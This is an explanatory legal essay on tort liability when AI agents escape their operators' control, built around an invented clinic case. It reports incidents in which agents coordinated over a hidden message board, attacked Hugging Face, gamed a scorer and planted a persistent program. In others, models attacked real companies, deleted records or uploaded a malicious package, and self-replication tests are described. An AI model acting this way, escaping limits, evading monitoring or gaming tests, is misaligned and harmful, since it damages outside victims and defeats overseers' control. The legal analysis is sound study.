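# Strict liability for AI agents that escape their deployer's control

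## Negligence, strict liability and the parties to an AI accident

Strict liability for escaped AI agents is a proposed rule of tort law, the part of the law that lets people claim money from those who harmed them. An AI agent is an AI model and its surrounding software, which together act towards a goal without a person approving each step. Sometimes an agent crosses its operators' limits without permission and acts on strangers' computers. Under the proposed rule, the people who built or ran the agent would have to pay for the damage even if they had been careful.

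At present a victim's best-established claim is in negligence, which requires showing that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article on American law, Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. English lawyers have reached a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert body chaired by a senior judge, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), negligence will often govern accidental harm from AI where there is no contract, and without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning on the victim. The statement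 does not bind the courts, and no English court appears yet to have applied negligence to an AI failure.

Older rules for some dangers let a victim claim compensation even from a defendant who took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil begins his case for making AI developers pay with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and rubble from blasting that hits a bystander.

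### Tort claims and their defendants

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. The victim (the claimant, or in American usage the plaintiff) sues the defendant for damages, which are money meant to make up for the loss. Prosecutors do not bring tort cases, and defendants who lose do not go to prison. University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law* divides torts into intentional, negligent and strict-liability torts. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer and nobody at the company running it intended that, the victim will usually have to rely on negligence or strict liability.

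The defendant is always a person or an organisation. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that an AI system, like a dog, is an object in tort law. It can cause an injury but cannot owe anyone compensation for it. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026.

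Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told the same panel about a real escape, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*. He said that agents in an OpenAI training run gained internet access without authorisation and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face repelled the attack, by his account, so it is easier to work out who pays for what using an invented case with a definite loss.

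### An invented case: the clinic's server

Suppose a software firm trains a model and builds an agent on it. A logistics company licenses and runs the agent, and one of the company's analysts tells it to find cheap computing power for a large forecasting job. The agent finds a server with a weak password, logs in, copies itself onto it and deletes files to make room. The server belongs to a medical clinic, and the files are its patient records. The clinic pays $80,000 to have them rebuilt and loses $120,000 in fees from cancelled appointments.

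This story has four parties. The software firm is the developer, the organisation that trains the model or builds the agent. The logistics company is the deployer, which sets the agent running. The analyst is the user, who gives the agent its task; in other cases the user might be a customer of the deployer. The clinic is the outside victim. One organisation can hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI, for example, was both developer and deployer in the training run that Mehta described. When different parties hold these positions, knowledge and control are divided among them. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), in testimony against a liability bill, objected that a model's original developer can see little or nothing of how a deployer uses it.

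The deployer has contracts with both the developer and the analyst. The parties to each contract can agree in advance who bears which risk, adjust the price to match, or decline the deal. Freshfields reports that the UKJT expects contract to be the main means of allocating liability within an AI supply chain. The clinic had no contract with any of them, so it had no chance to ask for a warranty, an indemnity or a safer product, and it got no benefit from the forecasting job.

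The clinic also has no special relationship with the logistics company of the kind that sometimes creates stricter duties. An employer must provide its staff with a safe system of work, and a hospital must treat its patients safely. Under English law, both are likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm they had to guard against, even if using the system was not negligent. The clinic therefore has to rely on the general law of tort. Outside victims like the clinic are the central case for any rule about escaped agents because the choice between negligence and strict liability decides who bears the loss, and there is no contract to override that choice.

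### What the clinic must prove in negligence

LibreTexts' *Negligence*, an open textbook, lists four elements: duty, breach, causation and damages (a loss the law compensates). Because this is a civil case, the clinic has to show that each of the four is more likely true than not.

**Duty.** A company has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. According to an article in Lawfare, it owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can limit the duty but does not create it, so the clinic does not need a contract with the company. It does have to show that people in its position were foreseeably at risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that claimants will have trouble with foreseeability, because an agent acting autonomously may do harm in ways that are hard to anticipate. The company would argue that it could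 not have foreseen a break-in when it sent an agent to shop for computing power, though that argument is probably weaker since the attack on Hugging Face.

**Breach.** The clinic must next show that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. Legal fault of this kind is not the same as moral blame; a well-meaning engineer can be negligent. Some scholars reduce the test to an inequality, though others dispute it. Conduct is negligent when

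P × L > B

where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is what the defendant would have to give up to avoid the risk. Suppose the company could have confined the agent to a list of approved internet addresses, which would have kept it off the clinic's server and would have cost $500 per job in slower work. If one job in 100 without the list ends in a $200,000 break-in, then P × L is $2,000 and leaving the list out was careless. If the figure is one job in 1,000, P × L is only $200. Leaving the list out was then reasonable, and the unlucky clinic bears the whole $200,000 itself.

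Real disputes will not have such exact numbers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that developers may argue for a very large B because the benefits of AI agents far exceed even large risks. A court can more reliably compare the defendant's conduct with emerging industry practice on risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave before release). The clinic also needs evidence of what the defendant did, and the defendant holds most of it.

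**Causation.** The clinic must then show that the carelessness caused the loss. Lawyers often divide this element in two, and UBC Wiki notes that some scholars would count the halves as separate elements. Under the "but for" test of factual causation, the clinic must show that the records would have survived if the company had taken the precaution it left out. They might not have if the agent had a dozen other ways onto the server. English law relaxes the test in limited circumstances. If several careless parties together caused one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it, a claimant may succeed by showing that a defendant materially contributed. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why courts could not use this approach for AI.

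Legal causation concerns whether the link between conduct and harm is close enough to justify liability. A later act by someone else, such as a criminal who misuses a product, may break that link. The UKJT considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The agent's unplanned decision to break in, though it resembles a later act by someone else, would therefore probably not break the link if such break-ins were foreseeable. This helps the clinic against a careless company, but it does not mean that a careful one would have to pay, given what the same UKJT statement concludes about harm without fault.

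Injury to people and damage to property easily qualify as loss in negligence. Purely financial loss does not, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing it only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan explains. The clinic would therefore argue that the agent damaged its server by wiping part of the disk, and that the $80,000 and the $120,000 both followed from that damage. The company would answer that the machine still works and only information is missing. If the court agreed with the company, the clinic could recover little or nothing even if it proved gross carelessness.

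### What strict liability removes and what it keeps

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Osborne explains in *Strict Liability*, a chapter of a Canadian textbook, that the claimant does not need to prove wrongful conduct. Absent a defence, it is enough that the defendant caused the loss in the way the particular tort describes. The clinic would therefore not have to prove breach, one of its four tasks, but it would still have to prove causation and argue that deleted records are a recognised kind of loss.

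Strict liability also leaves some defences in place. Wagner (2012) observes in *Strict Liability* that courts still consider whether the victim was careless, though not whether the defendant was. The clinic's weak password therefore matters under both negligence and strict liability. A court that held the clinic a quarter responsible would cut its award from $200,000 to $150,000.

Wagner also cautions against contrasting negligence and strict liability too sharply. Courts expect more precautions of a reasonable person as the danger increases, so negligence moves closer to strict liability. The remaining difference is that when an accident happens even though the defendant took due care, only strict liability shifts the loss from the victim to the defendant.

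A Rhode Island bill shows how a legislature might write such a rule for AI. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would have made developers of very large models strictly liable to "non-users", whatever care they had taken. The victim would still have had to prove causation and the kind of harm that an ordinary negligence claim requires. The model's conduct also had to be such that a sane adult who did the same thing would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The bill therefore applied a version of the fault test to the model's behaviour instead of the developer's. The clinic would probably meet this condition, since a human contractor who guessed its password and wiped its files would be in serious legal trouble. It would also have to show that neither the analyst nor anyone who had modified the model intended the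 break-in or could reasonably have anticipated it. A House committee recommended holding the bill for further study in February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and its sponsor introduced a new version a year later that no longer limits the claim to non-users.

### Absolute, vicarious and product liability

Three other forms of liability without proof of the defendant's carelessness are easy to confuse with strict liability.

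Under absolute liability, the defendant has almost no defenses once the specified harm has occurred. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* gives the example of a home insurer, which pays for a fire even if the owner left the stove on, and treats workers' compensation as similar. Under strict liability, by contrast, the defendant can still argue that the victim was careless.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a tort that another person committed, most often an employer for an employee. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so the UKJT concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. But if the analyst carelessly instructed the agent, the logistics company could be vicariously liable for the analyst.

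Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product, but the victim has to prove the defect. Wagner argues that for faulty designs and missing warnings, this amounts to a disguised inquiry into whether the manufacturer took enough care. It is uncertain how far product liability covers AI agents. Ramakrishnan finds that no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, and the UKJT thinks the British rules will mostly apply to AI only when it is part of physical goods. Product liability is also difficult to apply to an agent that a developer runs in-house, because nobody has sold or distributed it.

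### When the choice of rule changes the result

If the law recognises the clinic's kind of loss and the strict-liability rule covers the logistics company, the clinic's chances against the company depend on what happened and what the clinic can prove.

| Facts | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a sensible precaution, and the clinic can prove it | Clinic recovers | Clinic recovers |
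| The company skipped a sensible precaution, but the clinic cannot prove it | Clinic loses | Clinic recovers |
| The company took all reasonable care, and the agent got out anyway | Clinic loses | Clinic recovers |
| The clinic cannot show whose agent it was | Clinic loses | Clinic loses |

The outcome in the second row depends partly on evidence, and courts could improve the clinic's position without abandoning negligence. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing or selectively kept logs should count against the developer or deployer that controlled them, and could shift the burden of proof. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clear malfunction alone. Either change would move some cases from the second row into the first.

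No rule of evidence can do that for the third row, because nobody was careless. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UKJT statement, told the Law Gazette that harm after a reasonable, non-negligent deployment had come up in the consultation as a possible "liability gap". How much this gap matters depends on how often agents escape from careful people, which the clinic example cannot show.

Strict liability does not help in the fourth row. The clinic has a wiped disk and the remains of a program it does not recognise, and it has nobody to sue until it can connect that program to the logistics company.

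## What counts as an AI agent escaping control

The clinic could have lost its files to an agent that was following instructions, a copy stolen from its developer, or an agent that had gone beyond what anyone allowed. A strict-liability rule for escapes would cover only the third case, so it needs a definition of escape that excludes the other two.

An AI agent escapes when it crosses a limit set by the people responsible for it, without permission, and so acts on outsiders' systems. Some lawyers already use "escape" in roughly this way. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a post on the UK Human Rights Blog, which is run by a barristers' chambers, treats the July attack on Hugging Face as an escape, but expresses doubt that English courts will create a new strict liability on that basis.

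The limit that an agent escapes may be a technical barrier or a rule. AI companies usually test risky abilities in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with little or no connection to the outside. But in an incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, the testers had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. Anthropic, the model's developer, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model then took actions there that nobody had authorised. If those actions reached strangers' systems, this was an escape, although no technical barrier had failed.

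Permission has to come from someone entitled to set or lift the limit. The agent's reasons do not matter, because the clinic loses its files whether the agent misread its instructions, cheated on a test or mistook a real company for a simulated one. Leaving reasons out also means a court does not have to decide what a model believed.

An escape counts only if its effects fall on outsiders. On 19 July 2026, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. That was a serious security failure, but it gave no outsider a legal claim. Loading a public web page does not count either, since the site's owner invites everyone to do that.

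### Grades of lost control

Escapes differ in how much power the operator (whoever runs the agent) still has to stop it. The clinic's case could take any of three forms.

| Grade | What happens at the clinic | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent runs on its operator's machines but acts on outsiders | It logs in from the logistics company's servers and deletes files | The operator switches the agent off |
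| 2. The agent leaves working code on outsiders' machines | It also installs a program that goes on using the clinic's server | The operator switches the agent off, and someone with access to the server removes the program |
| 3. Complete copies run where the operator cannot shut them down | The whole agent, model included, runs on the clinic's server and can start further copies | Someone finds and disables every copy |

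The difference between grades 2 and 3 depends on what "complete" means. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a working replica on other machines, with the model's weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. If an agent copied only its surrounding software onto the clinic's server, the copy would have to send every request to a model running elsewhere. If that model ran on the developer's servers, the developer could cut the copy off, and the case would stay at grade 2.

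The grades matter to liability because they show when the operator last had a chance to prevent the damage. At grade 1, a court can ask why nobody switched the agent off. At grade 3, the last chance may have come months before the harm, so a negligence claim has to rest on what the operator did before the copies got out. The grades do not measure harm, since a grade 1 agent can wipe a hospital's records in a minute and a grade 3 copy might sit idle for a year.

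### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The most fully documented escape is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August 2026. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

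OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company ran the agents in a sandbox and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Some of the evaluation's 898 tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

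Containment failed on 8 July. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a shared message board, and some agents reached the public internet. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some declined to take part, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes reasoning in which they called it unethical.

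Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days in its forensic timeline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Soham Mehta's remark that Hugging Face repelled the attack therefore understates how far the agents got. The agents also stored material in a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

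OpenAI and the outside investigators explain the attack a little differently. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' messages show them trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never installed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

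This was a grade 2 escape. The agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no copy of a model leaving OpenAI's machines, and the company could still stop the agents, though it did so late. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the breach the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the internal model's whole family and secured the weights, but it found one more running version on 29 July.

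The counts of agents and messages are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. The extent of the intrusion is better established, because OpenAI itself reports it and had strong reason not to exaggerate.

OpenAI's report also describes what was probably a smaller escape. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

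### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of text by attacking machines in a fictional scenario. Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the tests wrongly believed that the environment was closed off from the internet.

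In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the model also deleted records, which makes this the closest real counterpart to the clinic's case. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic does not describe either model leaving code behind, so both incidents belong at grade 1.

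Claude Mythos 5 caused a grade 2 escape. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems removed the package before Anthropic knew it existed.

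Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

It makes more sense to judge escape by the limits an operator meant to keep than only by those it stated or built. Anthropic meant its models to attack a simulation, and nobody had given them permission to attack real companies. Their instructions said that they had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits, so a defendant in Anthropic's position might argue that its models crossed no limit. If that argument worked, the rule would cover a careful operator but not one who forgot to give an order or build a barrier.

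The incidents also show why a legal definition should not depend on a model's beliefs. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had mostly mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It has since said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and METR has agreed to investigate.

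There may be many smaller, unconfirmed escapes. Volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and the volunteers have not linked most of the sites to any company.

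### Complete copies and the replication tests

No grade 3 escape had been publicly confirmed by early October 2026. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the three incidents the company disclosed in July. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI said there is "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Researchers have provoked attempts in experiments, however. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure.

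Whether an agent could succeed is a separate question. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills an agent needs to replicate: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it and staying there. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

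These figures come from separate tests of each skill, so they do not mean that a model had a 60% chance of getting away. AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could. A real agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and stay in place. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It explains that the tests are better evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can, because a model that fails at the component skills probably cannot do so.

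Air and colleagues, working with Palisade Research, tested the steps together by telling an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 29 of 36 (81%). Both were copying a different model, Qwen, because Anthropic does not let users download Claude's weights. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs (33%). These success rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. Some models refused often, including GPT-5.4, which did so in 46 of 82 runs.

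In another demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened until the researchers ended it.

A simple calculation shows how success rates affect spread. If each copy makes n attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then it leaves n × p new copies on average. The number of copies grows when

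n × p > 1

At a 33% success rate, four attempts per copy are enough. At 6%, the rate a larger Qwen model reached against the third server in a chain, it takes 17.

Outside the laboratory, p would probably be much lower. The target servers each had an easy flaw and no defences, whereas real networks often have monitoring and tools to block attacks, as Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) points out. The copies also needed specialised chips with a large memory, which a clinic's file server is unlikely to contain. And the agents were told to replicate, so the tests measured whether they could, not whether they would unprompted. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described the result as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. That is fair, but such intrusions succeed against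 real companies too, as Anthropic's incidents show. Grade 3 is now a plausible risk, though the law would be addressing it before any case has been confirmed.

### Published, stolen, misused and unnoticed agents

A developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights gives up the power to shut the model down. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards and the developer can no longer patch its weaknesses. This loss of control resembles grade 3, but it isn't an escape, because the developer permitted it. A victim who thinks the release was reckless is objecting to the decision to publish, not to an escape. If a company later builds an agent on the published weights and the agent breaks the company's limits, it has escaped the company's control, not the original developer's.

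Stealing a model is not an escape, because the definition concerns what the agent does, and in a theft it is a person who crosses a limit without permission. A thief who runs the stolen model becomes its deployer. If the model attacks a clinic on the thief's orders, the attack is deliberate and the agent has not escaped, although the developer may have been negligent in guarding the weights. But an agent that copied its own weights out of the developer's systems could reach grade 3.

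When a user orders an agent to spread, whether the agent has escaped depends on whose limits apply. Air and colleagues distinguish self-spreading agents that people release deliberately from agents that spread on their own initiative. A criminal who tells his own agent to spread has set no limit against spreading, so the agent has not escaped from him. But suppose the user is a customer of the logistics company, and the company forbids its agents to enter other people's servers. An agent that enters them on the customer's orders has escaped from the company. The victim could then have claims against the customer for an intentional wrong and against the company under an escape rule. The company would reply that the customer's order was an intervening act that broke the chain of legal causation.

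The last difficulty is an agent that its operator could have stopped but did not notice or take seriously. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the April incident at Anthropic went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's January incident stayed hidden until August.

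These agents still escaped, because an operator who fails to notice what an agent is doing has not permitted it. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June of activity inside the company's own network, but letting that run continue did not authorise an attack on another company two weeks later. The operator's inattention does not raise the grade of the escape, since the operator could have switched the agent off at any time. But it is evidence of carelessness, so the victim of an unnoticed escape may be able to win a negligence claim under existing law.

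## What victims can already claim without a new rule

A strict-liability rule is worth having only if existing law leaves victims of escaped agents without compensation. For most of the claims it could bring, the clinic must show that someone was careless or knew about the break-in. The European Union's new product liability rules require neither, but companies cannot claim compensation under them.

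### Negligence after the 2026 disclosures

Foreseeability was a weak point in the clinic's negligence claim, but every published escape makes it easier to prove. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company also described it as evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. After those statements, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

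Officials have warned the company too. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that California alleges the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. That distinction matters less for foreseeability, because OpenAI could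 learn of the risk from near misses too.

The logistics company is in a better position than OpenAI. A court would ask what a reasonable company in its place should have known, and by late 2026 anyone who followed the news knew that agents had broken into strangers' servers. But the best-documented cases happened while developers were testing their agents' hacking skills, so the company can argue that those cases are poor evidence of what an office agent will do on an ordinary task.

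Known escapes also raise the standard of care. In the earlier example, a list of approved addresses cost $500 per job and a break-in cost $200,000. Leaving out the list is careless if the probability of a break-in on a job exceeds 500/200,000, or one in 400. Each reported incident gives the clinic's lawyers better grounds to argue that the probability is higher than that. These arguments don't help the clinic if the company was careful.

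The clinic would also need the company's records. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted correspondence. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. An attorney general can demand documents before suing, but to pursue its $200,000 claim the clinic would normally have to sue first and then pay lawyers and experts to examine the logs.

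### Trespass and the computer-crime statutes

Trespass to goods, which American lawyers call trespass to chattels, is a deliberate interference with someone else's movable property. American courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s, when internet companies used it against senders of bulk email. The interference must cause some harm. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff, because the messages neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning. The clinic could probably show harm, since the agent erased its files and took up its disk space, but a victim might not be able to if an agent only copied its data.

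Intention is the bigger obstacle. The defendant must have meant to interfere with the property or known that interference was practically certain, but need not have wanted to do harm. The analyst wanted cheap computing power and had never heard of the clinic. If staff at the logistics company saw the agent inside the clinic's server and let it carry on, the clinic's claim would be much stronger from that moment.

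The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. They usually need losses of at least $5,000 within a year, although some other harms, including interference with medical care, are enough. Loss under the Act includes revenue lost through an interruption of service and the cost of restoring data, so the clinic could avoid arguing over whether a wiped disk is damaged property.

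The clinic would still have to prove an intentional act. Even the Act's least demanding provision on damage, which covers harm the defendant neither intended nor foresaw, applies only if he intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The logistics company can reply that it intended no such access. The Act also rules out claims for negligent design or manufacture of software, so the clinic could not sue under it for bad engineering either.

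California's statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the part that covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. That wording could fit an operator who sends out an agent. The computer's owner can sue for compensation, including the cost of checking whether the intruder changed anything, and there is no $5,000 minimum. But the owner has to prove knowledge, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts.

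Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, is suing OpenAI. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness.

Relying on the agents' knowledge would be new in law, because tort law treats an AI system as an object and no settled rule attributes an object's "knowledge" to its owner. If a court adopted such a rule, judges would have to decide what the model believed, and even a careful company would have to pay whenever its agent knew it was trespassing, which would be close to strict liability.

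The employees' knowledge is a more conventional basis for a section 502 claim. Wilful blindness in American law generally means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. LASST says OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before containment failed again. OpenAI could answer that knowing its agents had misused a tool on its own network is different from knowing that they would break into another company. If a court agreed, LASST would have evidence only of carelessness, which does not violate section 502.

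### California's bar on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

This removes a defense but does not create a claim, so it is not strict liability. If the clinic is in California and sues for negligence, the logistics company cannot defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, and if the jury agrees, the clinic loses. Under the section, a defendant can also offer evidence about causation and foreseeability.

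A company may still argue that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, but in practice that comes close to the forbidden defence that the agent acted by itself. A judge who read the ban on that defence broadly might exclude much of the company's evidence about how independently the agent behaved, while a narrow reading would only stop the company from presenting the agent as a separate culprit. Under either reading, a plaintiff must still prove the knowledge that section 502 requires, so the ban is likely to help plaintiffs more in negligence claims than in LASST's case.

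### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. It must affect a community or a considerable number of people, so a break-in at one clinic would not normally qualify. If an agent broke into hundreds of servers, a state could sue. The clinic itself could sue only if it had suffered a special injury, different from the public's.

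California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs its social value. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state also accuses the company of impeding Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. An advantage of this theory is that a court can act before a disaster. But the state must show that scattered intrusions and a risk of worse ones already interfere with a public right.

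Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids. But New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta in 2026 to remedy a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Such money goes towards ending the public harm, so the clinic could not count on any of it to pay for its records.

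### Product liability and the EU directive

Under American product liability law, the clinic could sue the developer as a bystander, without a contract, if it could prove that the agent was a defective product. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI makes this argument about ChatGPT. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a product, that it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. Each point is open to dispute, including whether software is a product.

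Florida also pleads that ChatGPT was defective when it left OpenAI's control and reached users. The research model behind most of the July attack had no users outside the company, so Hugging Face would find it hard to bring a similar claim. The type of loss also matters. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, have brought strict product liability claims against OpenAI, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Product liability covers a death, but it generally does not cover a company's lost revenue when there is no injury or property damage.

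In Europe, Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU member states must write it into their national law. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

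Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful the manufacturer was. Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. An agent that breaks into strangers' computers when its user asked for cheap computing power would probably count as defective.

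The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but two articles make this easier:

- **Article 9** lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.
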